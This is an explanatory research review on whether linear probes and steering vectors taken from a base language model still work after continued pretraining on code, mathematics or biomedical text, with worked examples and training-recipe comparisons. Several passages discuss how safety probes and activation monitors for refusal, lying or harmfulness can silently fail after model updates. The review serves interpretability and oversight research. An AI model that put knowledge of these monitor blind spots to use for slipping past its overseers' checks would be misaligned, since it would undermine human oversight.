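# Do concept probes and steering vectors survive continued pretraining on code, mathematics or biomedicine?

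## What continued pretraining and concept directions are

Continued pretraining means further training a finished language model on a large new body of text, usually billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from one field such as program code, mathematics or biomedicine. The general model before this training is the base model, and the specialised model after it is the adapted model. A concept direction is a vector inside a model that separates texts with some property from texts without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which researchers have found such directions.

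Researchers use a concept direction to detect the concept or to push the model's output toward it. They normally extract the direction from one model, and continued pretraining then changes weights throughout that model. It is an open practical question whether a direction from the base model still works in the adapted model. It is also unclear whether the direction drifts further when developers re-warm the learning rate, which means raising the rate again at the start of continued pretraining after it decayed during the original run.

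### Continued pretraining beside other kinds of further training

A base model learns by predicting the next token in a large, varied collection of text. Continued pretraining trains the model further on different text, with roughly the same objective. Code Llama, Meta's family of code models, is a typical case. According to *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025), it starts from the weights of Llama 2 and trains on 500 billion tokens, of which 85% are code, 8% are discussions that mix code with prose, and 7% are ordinary prose, included to preserve the model's ability with natural language. The 7-billion-parameter version also learns infilling, which means predicting missing code from the code on both sides of it. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on recognising a model's ancestry from its activations, cites another descendant of Llama 2 with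 up to 700 billion tokens of additional training.

Instruction tuning, by contrast, is meant to turn a base model into an assistant. Its usual stages, as *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes them, are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. It uses far less data than continued pretraining. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of small reasoning models, a heavy version, took about 800,000 samples (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). Even at 10,000 tokens per sample, that would be 8 billion tokens, less than 2% of what Code Llama received. Fine-tunes for a single task are usually smaller still, and many freeze the original weights and train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights.

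These differences matter because most tests of old directions use instruction-tuned or adapter-tuned successors. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view that Laubrock discusses, instruction tuning adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. If so, a direction's survival through instruction tuning is weak evidence that it would survive training on hundreds of billions of tokens of code. However, continued pretraining keeps the old objective and often some of the old kind of text, and both could help preserve existing structure.

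### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of several dozen layers. The model keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. The vector's length depends only on the architecture. It is 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Continued pretraining usually doesn't change the architecture, so the base and adapted models have vectors of the same length at matching layers, and a researcher can apply a vector from one model to the other without converting it.

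Even when two models' activation vectors have the same length, there is no reason to expect the models to use their coordinates in the same way if they started from different random weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from layer 18 of Llama-2-7B to tell true answers from false ones, then ran it on other models. It reached about 80% accuracy on fine-tuned descendants of Llama-2-7B and about 50%, the level of guessing, on unrelated models such as Mistral 7B. Fine-tuned models evidently keep much of the original model's coordinate system, but it is uncertain how much of it lasts through a long training run on a new domain.

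### Extracting a direction

Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction for sentiment. They start with reviews labeled positive or negative, run each one through the model, and record the residual-stream vector $h$ at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over several tokens.

The simplest recipe is the difference of means, which subtracts the average vector of the negative reviews from that of the positive ones:

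$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in \text{positive}} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in \text{negative}} h_i$$

Logistic regression instead searches for a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ that turn each activation into a good estimate of the probability that the review is positive:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

The search minimises the cross-entropy loss, in which $y_i$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one:

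$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

A linear classifier that predicts a concept from the activations at one layer is called a probe. A difference of means with a threshold is also a probe. Logistic regression and the difference of means can give noticeably different vectors from the same data, because logistic regression may put weight on a coordinate only to cancel noise in another, while the difference of means depends only on the two averages.

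Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and four reviews produce the activations in the table. The activations average $(4, 2)$ for the positive reviews and $(0, 2)$ for the negative ones, so the difference of means is $w = (4, 0)$. The threshold is 8, the dot product of $w$ with the midpoint between the averages, $(2, 2)$.

| Review | Base activation | Score with old vector (4, 0) | Adapted activation | Score with old vector (4, 0) | Score with new vector (0, 4) |
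|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" (positive) | (4, 1) | 16 | (1, 4) | 4 | 16 |
| "I would watch it again" (positive) | (4, 3) | 16 | (3, 4) | 12 | 16 |
| "Two hours I want back" (negative) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| "Flat and badly acted" (negative) | (0, 3) | 0 | (3, 0) | 12 | 0 |

### Reading and steering with one vector

The researcher classifies the sentiment of a new text by comparing the dot product $w \cdot h$ with the threshold. In the base model, the positive reviews score 16 and the negative ones score 0, so the probe classifies them all correctly.

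Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the threshold is bad. If further training added 3 to the first coordinate of every base activation, the scores would become 28 and 12. The AUC would still be 1, but every review would score above the threshold of 8 and be classified as positive. A threshold can also fail on new data when the model hasn't changed. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

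Steering uses the same vector for addition. During generation the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ at the chosen layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the remaining layers compute from the altered value. In the example, adding $w$ once to the negative activation $(0, 1)$ gives $(4, 1)$, which is exactly the activation of the first positive review. A vector in this role is a steering vector. Its strength needs care when it moves between models, because the typical size of the residual stream can change with training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore rescale the vector and express its strength as a fraction of the average activation length in the model that receives it:

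$$h \leftarrow h + c \cdot \mu \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $\mu$ is that average length and $c$ is the chosen fraction.

A method that detects concepts well in a model may not steer that same model well. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. Difference of means was among the best at detecting concepts, but plain prompting beat every vector method at changing the output.

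### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Does the direction survive?" can mean at least three things, and a study that answers one of them often leaves the others untouched.

*Decodability* is whether any linear probe can recover the concept from the adapted model's activations. To test this, researchers train a new probe on those activations. This is the adapted model's own probe, and its accuracy is the upper limit for a probe trained before the continued pretraining.

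A *transferred probe* is the base model's probe applied unchanged to the model after continued pretraining, with its original weights, scaling and threshold. *Probe transfer* concerns whether that probe still works.

*Steering transfer* concerns behaviour: whether adding the base model's vector to the adapted model's residual stream still shifts what the model writes.

The right-hand side of the table shows how decodability can hold while probe transfer fails. In this hypothetical case, continued pretraining has swapped the roles of the two coordinates. A fresh difference of means on the adapted activations gives $(0, 4)$, which separates the reviews perfectly, so sentiment is still fully decodable. The old vector $(4, 0)$ now gives one positive and one negative review a score of 4 and the other two a score of 12, so its AUC is 0.5. Steering with it also fails in this toy case, because adding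 $(4, 0)$ doesn't change the second coordinate, which now encodes sentiment. Real models seldom change this drastically, and a direction can rotate by a moderate angle without much harm to the probe.

Milder versions of the same split occur in practice. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze safety probes from two chat models and applied them after LoRA fine-tuning. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in about 43% of cases. Retraining the probes on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was mostly still there, but the old probes were no longer aligned with it.

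Some losses remain even when the probe is retrained. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked a probe through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The probe decoded which task the prompt had assigned to which name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. About half of the decline therefore remained after refitting, and someone who measured only the frozen probe could wrongly attribute all of it to misalignment. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution, however, that the two numbers do not cleanly separate rotation from lost information. Neither study used continued pretraining, but both show why a transferred probe's score means little without the own probe's score.

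Whether a steering vector still works after continued pretraining depends on how the later layers use it, which probes don't measure. A probe can decode a concept that has little influence on the output. Laubrock found that probes could recover the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model tested, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. A probe trained before continued pretraining might therefore still classify well after its vector has stopped changing the model's behaviour.

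A steering vector can also keep working after the model's own direction for the concept has changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for traits such as malice and sycophancy from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, an angle of roughly 70 degrees, yet early vectors still steered the finished chat model. One plausible reason is that adding a large multiple of a poorly aligned vector still moves the activations far enough along the right one to have an effect.

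Braun notes that the effect of a steering vector varies from input to input, and that some behaviours resist steering altogether. If a vector from the base model does nothing in an adapted model, the failure is therefore informative only if that vector worked in the base model and a freshly extracted one works in the adapted model.

### Why reuse a direction at all

Fitting a probe often takes only a few hundred examples and a few seconds of computation, but the steps before and after it take more work. According to Tsatsos, retraining for each successor model involves collecting labelled prompts, extracting the new model's activations and fitting again. A careful developer must also choose a layer, set a threshold and measure false alarms on realistic data. One base model may have dozens of derivatives, and the developer would repeat all this for each. To avoid similar repetition, Choi,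 Choi and colleagues (2026) use a related technique in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, scoring the base model's attention heads for truthfulness once and reusing the scores in its descendants.

Reusing a probe or steering vector saves more work when the concept concerns the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse or is lying, because a replacement would need new labels for each derivative model. When the concept concerns the text, such as whether a review is positive or a request is harmful, the old labels remain valid and only extraction, fitting and validation must be repeated. Reuse also saves the most work for someone who has the vector but not the data behind it, such as an outside auditor.

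### How little direct evidence there is

Few studies test old directions on domain-adapted models. Searches of arXiv up to late 2026 found no study that tests both probes and steering vectors for all three of sentiment, truth and harmfulness on a model adapted by continued pretraining, though they could have missed work published elsewhere. The closest studies examine other kinds of model change. Tsatsos includes a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but uses it as the starting point, with distilled and instruction-tuned models as its successors. Duan studies updates made with adapters and quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. Moskvoretskii and colleagues follow one general model through its own pretraining and post-training.

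The closest work on steering is *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), which moved vectors from Qwen2.5 base models into the Qwen2.5-Math models. The transferred vectors gave the Math models about a third of the gain those models got from their own vectors. However, the vectors came from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and represented better problem-solving in general, not sentiment, truth or harmfulness.

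## How the code, math and biomedical models were trained

Qwen2.5-Math, the model family to which Sinii and colleagues transferred their vectors, was trained on more than a trillion tokens beyond its base model. The figure for BioMistral, a biomedical model, is about 4.5 billion. Both runs count as continued pretraining, but a saved direction probably has to withstand much more change in Qwen2.5-Math. The recipes also differ in learning rate, how much general text they keep, and whether the developers changed the vocabulary or the way the model encodes word order.

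### The recipes

Code models have received the most additional training. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports training the 70-billion-parameter version of its model on a trillion tokens, twice as many as the smaller versions. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a run more than five times as long, with 5.2 trillion tokens in short sequences and then about 300 billion tokens of long-context code. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model for coding agents, whose continued pretraining covered "trillions of tokens" and was meant to "shift representations" toward code and agent work. The mixture included transcripts of agents at work and a little instruction-following data, so this training is not clearly separate from instruction tuning.

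Two of the three math families started from code models. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, used Code Llama. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, used DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 because they had noticed that a code model was a better starting point for mathematics than a general one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, used general models, the Qwen2.5 base series. They had started the previous generation, Qwen2-Math, from intermediate checkpoints of Qwen2, so the released Qwen2 models are close to its starting point but not identical to it. They call the Qwen2.5-Math setup similar, so it may also have started from intermediate checkpoints. If so, part of any difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math does not come from the math training.

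The biomedical runs are smaller. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2 on about 47 billion tokens, mostly medical papers. *PMC-LLaMA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) started from the first LLaMA and made five passes over roughly 4 billion tokens of textbooks, mixed with papers and general text in a 15:4:1 ratio, which implies about 27 billion tokens in all. It then instruction-tuned the result, so the final PMC-LLaMA carries the effects of both stages.

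In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) started from a chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct, so a fair test of a probe transferred to BioMistral would take the probe from that model rather than from the plain Mistral 7B. The DeFineMed family of German medical models also started from chat models. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) then merged each trained model with the chat model it started from, interpolating between the two sets of weights to recover the ability to follow instructions.

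In the table, "not stated" means the developers' account of pretraining omits the detail, and "≈" marks totals calculated from their figures. The rotary base is a constant in the position encoding.

| Model | Starting model | Added tokens | Data mixture | Peak learning rate and schedule | Vocabulary, context length, rotary base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | 500B, then ≈6B in long sequences | 85% code, 8% text about code, 7% general text | $3\times10^{-4}$, 1,000 warm-up steps, cosine to 1/30 of peak; then $2\times10^{-5}$ | Four infilling tokens; 4,096 to 16,384; base 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
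| Llemma 7B | Code Llama 7B | 200B | 95% mathematics, 3% code, 2% general text | $1\times10^{-4}$, 500 warm-up steps, cosine | Context 4,096; base back to 10,000 |
| Llemma 34B | Code Llama 34B | 50B | Same as 7B | $5\times10^{-5}$, 500 warm-up steps, decay to 1/30 of peak | Context 4,096; base stays at 1,000,000 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 7B | 500B | 70% mathematics and scientific papers, 20% code, 10% general text | $4.2\times10^{-4}$, 2,000 warm-up steps, two step-downs to 10% of peak | Context 4K; other changes not stated |
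| Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5 | Over 1T | Mathematical web pages, code, exams, synthetic problems; general share not stated | Not stated | Context 4K; other changes not stated |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5 | 5.5T | 70% code, 20% general text, 10% mathematics | Not stated | New code tokens; 8,192 to 32,768; base 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3-Next | "Trillions" | Mostly natural code and web text, some synthetic; shares not stated | Not stated | 32,768 to 262,144; base not stated |
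| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 47B | 99% medical, 1% general text | $3\times10^{-4}$, 2,000 warm-up steps, cosine to 1/10 of peak | New formatting tokens; context 2,048 |
| PMC-LLaMA | LLaMA | ≈27B | 75% textbooks, 20% papers, 5% general text | $2\times10^{-5}$; schedule not stated | Context 2,048; other changes not stated |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | ≈4.5B | Medical papers; no replay mentioned | $2\times10^{-5}$, no warm-up, cosine | Context 2,048; other changes not stated |
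| DeFineMed 7B (Qwen) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ≈19B | German medical web pages | 500 warm-up steps, linear decay | Merged with starting model afterwards |

### From Llama 2 to Code Llama to Llemma

Llemma is the most useful of these models for tracking a direction through extensive further training, because the developers described every training stage leading to the 7-billion-parameter model in some detail.

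All three stages use roughly the same kind of learning-rate schedule. As *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes it, the rate first climbs in a straight line to its maximum $\eta_{\max}$, which is the warm-up. It then falls to a minimum $\eta_{\min}$ along half a cosine wave:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-t_{\text{warm}})}{t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{warm}}}\right)$$

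Here $t$ is the training step, $t_{\text{warm}}$ is the step at which warm-up ends and $t_{\text{end}}$ is the last planned step.

Meta trained the original model on 2 trillion tokens. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the learning rate peaked at $3\times10^{-4}$ and decayed to a tenth of that, or $3\times10^{-5}$.

For Code Llama, Rozière and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, back to its original peak. This gave them their best results, although finished models are usually trained further at a lower rate. During training, the rate fell to $1\times10^{-5}$ over 500 billion tokens, or 125,000 steps of 4 million tokens each. To prepare the model for long inputs, they then raised the rotary base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and trained for another 3,000 steps on sequences of 16,384 tokens, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$.

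Azerbayev and colleagues first reset the rotary base of the 7B model to 10,000 so that they or others could repeat the long-context stage later. They then re-warmed the learning rate to $1\times10^{-4}$ and started a schedule of 48,000 steps. The run ended after step 42,000, when the loss became undefined, probably because of unstable optimisation or a hardware failure. By the formula above, the learning rate at that point was about $7\times10^{-6}$, roughly double the planned minimum. The published figure of 200 billion tokens appears to describe the planned run, since 42,000 steps of 4 million tokens come to about 170 billion.

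A probe trained on Llama 2 7B and applied to Llemma must survive two learning-rate re-warmings, two changes of rotary base and close to 700 billion tokens of further training, about a third of what Llama 2 received. The 700 billion figure, cited by Zhang and colleagues, is the sum of the published token counts for Code Llama and Llemma. A probe trained on Code Llama has to survive only the second round of training, which produced Llemma. If a Llama 2 probe fails on Llemma, testing it on Code Llama can show whether it had already failed after the first round.

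Results from the 7B line may not carry over to the 34-billion-parameter line, which was trained differently. Code Llama 34B was trained without infilling, and Llemma 34B kept the large rotary base because Azerbayev and colleagues lacked the compute to check that reducing it was harmless.

### More tokens and higher rates

The distance that training moves a weight matrix $W$ cannot exceed the sum of the individual steps. If step $t$ has learning rate $\eta_t$ and the optimiser proposes update $u_t$, then

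$$\lVert W_T - W_0 \rVert \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\,\lVert u_t \rVert$$

Most of these developers report using AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its updates so that their typical size stays roughly constant. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is therefore a crude gauge of how far the weights could move. The sum is about 82 for Llama 2 7B's original pretraining, 19 for Code Llama's main stage, 2.5 for Llemma 7B and 0.02 for BioMistral (assuming BioMistral's rate decayed to near zero). By this gauge, Code Llama's weights could move nearly a thousand times as far as BioMistral's, and weights in the Llemma lineage could move about eight times as far in the first round of continued pretraining as in the second.

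A run may not use all of that room, since successive updates can cancel. Some evidence suggests that most of the change comes early. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen chat models on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and saved 18 checkpoints of each. They compared each checkpoint's distribution of output tokens with that of its starting model. Among the five models whose curves clearly levelled off, the shift reached 90% of its fitted total after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. Accuracy on medical exam questions took longer, a median of 3.5 billion. If activations change on a similar schedule to outputs, the first few billion tokens could do a large share of the damage to a probe, and Code Llama's training might not do a hundred times as much damage as BioMistral's. However, the study measured only outputs,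 and did so after merging each checkpoint with the starting model, which could hide later movement.

It is also a hypothesis that larger weight changes shift concept directions more. Training could change much of what a model knows about Python and barely affect the part that separates good reviews from bad ones.

### General text in the mixture

The one certain effect of replay is that training penalizes the model for getting worse at predicting ordinary prose, because errors on that prose contribute to the gradient whenever a batch contains it. The amount of replay varies widely. Code Llama's 7% is 35 billion tokens, while Meditron's 1% is 420 million.

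The general text also varies in how closely it resembles the original pretraining data. Hui and colleagues took theirs from Qwen2.5's own pretraining corpus. Llama 2's corpus is undisclosed, so Azerbayev and colleagues used the Pile, an older public collection, and Hernández Cano and colleagues used RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training data.

Hui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on different data mixtures and found that the mixture can greatly affect general ability. The version trained only on code scored 42.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the version trained on 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics scored 62.9. Their scores on common coding benchmarks were close, at 49.8 and 48.3 respectively. The shares of text and mathematics rose together, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from general text.

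Replay plausibly protects concept directions too, but the loss does not require it, because the loss depends only on the model's predictions. If training rotates the representation of sentiment and adjusts the later layers to match, the model can predict film reviews as well as before while the old probe fails. Replay should help keep sentiment decodable, since representing sentiment helps the model predict the replayed text. It is less clear whether replay also keeps sentiment in the same coordinates. It might, because a model that already predicts prose well gets little gradient from prose, and so little pressure to change how it processes prose.

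### New tokens and the splitting of prompts

A probe's input depends on how the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, divides the prompt. If developers add ordinary words to the vocabulary, some prompts split differently. A word that took three tokens may now take one, which shifts the position of every later token and changes how much each word counts in an average over tokens. This can change a probe's score before continued pretraining has altered any of the model's weights.

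The models in the table mostly avoid this problem. Rozière and colleagues added four tokens that mark the parts of an infilling exercise. Hui and colleagues kept Qwen2.5's vocabulary and added markers for infilling, repository names and file boundaries. Hernández Cano and colleagues added tokens to Meditron for things like citations, figure references and formulas. A normal English sentence contains none of these markers, so it should split into the same tokens as in the base model, and a researcher can confirm this by comparing the two lists of token IDs. When a prompt does use the markers, the base model has no corresponding activations at those positions, and a transferred probe was not trained on anything like them.

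Training on infilling may have a subtler effect. Rozière and colleagues rearranged each document with a probability of 0.9, cutting it into three parts and moving the middle part to the end. In half of the rearranged documents, they also put the last part before the first. This changes which text comes earlier in the model's input, and it could conceivably change how the model accumulates information about a text by the last token. None of the recipe papers listed here tests that.

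### A different rotary base

Transformers need some way to represent word order. In these models, attention, the operation by which one token draws information from earlier ones, compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. Rotary position encoding turns pairs of coordinates in both vectors by an angle that grows with position. For a query and a key $n$ tokens apart, pair $i$ ends up turned by a relative angle of

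$$n\,\theta^{-2i/d}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $\theta$ is the rotary base. The first pair ($i=0$) turns by one radian per token whatever the base. The pair halfway through the list ($i=d/4$) turns by $1/\sqrt{\theta}$ radians per token. With a base of 10,000, two tokens that are 100 apart therefore differ by 1 radian in this pair, or about 57 degrees. With a base of 1,000,000 they differ by less than 6 degrees.

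Changing only this constant in Llama 2 would immediately change the attention scores, and therefore the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream. The first token would be unaffected because it can attend only to itself, and nearby tokens would usually be affected less than distant ones. These effects follow from the formula. Increasing the maximum context length does not affect a short prompt unless the rotary base also changes.

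What remains after further training is harder to predict. The 7B version of Code Llama was trained for only 3,000 steps with the new base, yet Rozière and colleagues report that the long-context stage had only a moderate impact on standard coding benchmarks. This suggests that the weights compensated for much of the change, though they could have done so without restoring the old activations.

Code Llama 7B was trained with a RoPE base of 10,000 for its first 500 billion tokens and 1,000,000 for its last 6 billion. Llemma 7B, which was trained from Code Llama, returned to 10,000, so in this respect it is closer to Llama 2 than Code Llama is. A probe applied to long prompts could in principle do worse on Code Llama than on Llemma, even though Llemma has had more training.

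### Why comparing released models cannot isolate a cause

If a truth probe from Llama 2 7B worked on Meditron 7B but failed on Code Llama 7B, the failure could have several causes. The two models are one of the better-matched pairs available because they have the same parent and the same peak learning rate. But Code Llama was trained on ten times as many tokens, in a different domain, with infilling and a long-context stage that used a new rotary base. Its training data also had seven times the share of general text, so if replaying general text protects concept directions, the comparison would understate the harm done by the other differences.

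Comparing more models does not help much, because domain, learning rate and token count tend to vary together. BioMistral and PMC-LLaMA, both biomedical models, had short runs and used the lowest disclosed peak learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$. The two longest runs with a published rate, Code Llama and DeepSeekMath, used high rates and trained mainly on code or mathematics. If probes survived better on the biomedical models, the domain, the learning rate or the token count could explain it equally well. The Qwen code and math models cannot help separate these explanations, because the descriptions of their pretraining omit the learning rate. Even the two sizes of Llemma differ in peak learning rate, token count and rotary base.

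Some releases allow a narrower comparison. Labrak and colleagues, for example, published BioMistral both as trained and merged with Mistral 7B Instruct by several methods. Testing one probe on all of these versions would show the effect of merging, because they share the same training run.

To study the other ingredients, researchers need to train models themselves and vary one thing at a time. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) did this for the type of data in *Diffract*. They continued training checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open general model, on mathematics, code, instruction data or general text, with the same kind of learning-rate schedule each time. In the attention weights they compared across domains, general text rotated the main directions of the matrices least, and mathematics and instruction data rotated them more. This fits the idea that familiar text disturbs a model less, although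 the comparison was of weights, not probes. The learning rate began at its final value from the original pretraining and fell to zero, so these runs cannot show the effect of re-warming.

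## How far continued pretraining moves weights and activations

Weight changes like those Borodin and colleagues measured affect a saved probe only if they change the activations it reads. In the best-known measurement of activations in real adapted models, an early result from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Code Llama and Llemma and found similarities above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is much weaker evidence that a concept direction survives than it seems, because their similarity measure doesn't depend on which way the activations point.

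### Llama 2 and its descendants

To test for shared ancestry, Zhang and colleagues ran the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, through each model. They then compared the activations at layer 18 using linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KHKH)\,\text{tr}(LHLH)}},\qquad K=XX^\top,\quad L=YY^\top,\quad H=I-\tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

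$X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row for each of the $m$ samples. Each entry of $K$ is the dot product of two samples' activations in the first model, so $K$ is a table of how similarly that model represents each pair of samples. $L$ is the same table for the second model, and $H$ removes the averages. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two centred tables.

The table gives the results beside two comparisons of weights.

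| Successor of Llama-2-7B | Further training (tokens) | CKA, layer 18 | Cosine of all weights | Similarity of terms from last two layers' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5M | 0.9950 | 0.9979 | 0.9952 |
| Vicuna 1.5 (chat) | 370M | 0.9985 | 0.9985 | 0.9949 |
| WizardMath (math instructions) | 1.8B | 0.9979 | 0.0250 | 0.9994 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13B | 0.9974 | 0.0127 | 0.4996 |
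| Code Llama | 500B | 0.9947 | 0.0105 | 0.2550 |
| Llemma | 700B | 0.9962 | 0.0098 | 0.2257 |

Unrelated models averaged a CKA of 0.2223 at the same layer, so CKA clearly separates related models from unrelated ones. But it doesn't track the amount of extra training. Code Llama and the finance model have almost the same score, although Code Llama was trained on 100,000 times as many extra tokens. Llemma scores slightly higher than Code Llama, the model it was trained from.

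The gap between related and unrelated models also depends on the text used. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA and about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements.

### Why a score near 1 does not protect a saved vector

Suppose continued pretraining rotated every activation in the same way, so that $Y=XR$ for some rotation $R$. Since $RR^\top=I$,

$$YY^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

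and CKA is exactly 1. In the toy example of four film reviews, CKA between the base and adapted activations is 1, although the old sentiment vector fails. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar change on a real model by shuffling the coordinates of Llama-2-7B. CKA stayed at 1.0000. This is useful for catching someone who disguises a stolen model, but a probe that expects the original order would fail.

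Ordinary training is unlikely to shuffle coordinates so neatly. A more realistic problem is that the strongest patterns in the activations dominate CKA. The formula can be rewritten in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(a_i\cdot b_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances of the two models' components, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are unit vectors of the samples' scores on them. Suppose that both models share a component with variance 100 and each has a second one with variance 10. If training replaced the second component with an unrelated one, CKA would still be $10{,}000/10{,}100$, or 0.99. A concept such as truth could easily account for less variance than this second component, so the concept's direction could change completely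 even with Code Llama's CKA of 0.9947.

Comparisons between layers show that a probe can lose accuracy even when average CKA is high. Models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.9585 with it across all pairs of layers, including mismatched ones. Yet a truth classifier trained on layer 18 of Llama-2-7B fell from 80% accuracy to 67% when applied to layer 30 of the same model.

CKA is also a poor measure of small differences between related models. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, reran the method in September 2026 on 34 checkpoints, 22 of which had a documented parent. They used last-token activations from 200 TruthfulQA statements and standardised each coordinate. CKA separated true parents from models of other families well, with an AUC of 0.9679, but it ranked the true parent first in only 15 of the 22 cases and in the top three in 21. Only three of the 22 links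 were code, math or task fine-tunes, and most of the others were instruction-tuned or quantised models, so the rerun provides little evidence about long domain training. It does suggest that the difference between 0.9947 and 0.9962 means little.

### Are the weights really almost unrelated?

The weight cosines near 0.01 seem to show the opposite. Taken literally, they mean that Code Llama's weights are nearly perpendicular to Llama 2's. In the same set of comparisons, OpenLLaMA, which other developers trained from scratch with the same architecture, had a cosine of 0.0194 with a close copy of Llama 2. By this measure, Code Llama would be no closer to its parent than an unrelated model is.

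WizardMath gives the clearest reason to doubt this. Its weight cosine is 0.0250, but its similarity on terms from the last two layers is 0.9994. Vicuna, with about a fifth as much further training, has a weight cosine of 0.9985. Zhang and colleagues attribute WizardMath's low weight cosine to the amount of fine-tuning, but an error in the comparison is much more likely.

The probable cause is that the method flattens all the weights into one long vector. A model's embedding matrix has one row for each token in its vocabulary. Adding one token to a 7B Llama model adds 4,096 numbers, which shifts every later weight by 4,096 places. The cosine then compares each of them with an unrelated weight. Chinese-LLaMA-2 has an expanded vocabulary, Code Llama has extra tokens for infilling, and Llemma started from Code Llama. A single padding token, which is often added in fine-tuning, would be enough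 to cause the same shift in WizardMath.

The size of the cosines fits this explanation. Llama 2's embedding matrix contains about 131 million of the model's 6.7 billion weights, or 2%. If the matrix came first in the flattened vector, it would be the only large part still aligned, and the cosine would be roughly 0.02. The four low scores range from about 0.01 to 0.025.

However, the weights of Code Llama and Llemma probably did change a lot. The problem that distorted WizardMath's weight cosine did not affect its other weight score, so the fall in that score to 0.2550 for Code Llama is harder to dismiss. But the score covers only the last two layers, which may change more than the middle layers where researchers often place probes.

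### Strengths stay, directions turn

Borodin and colleagues avoided the flattening problem by comparing one matrix at a time. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix $W$ into simple components. For an activation written as a row vector $x$,

$$xW=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i^\top$$

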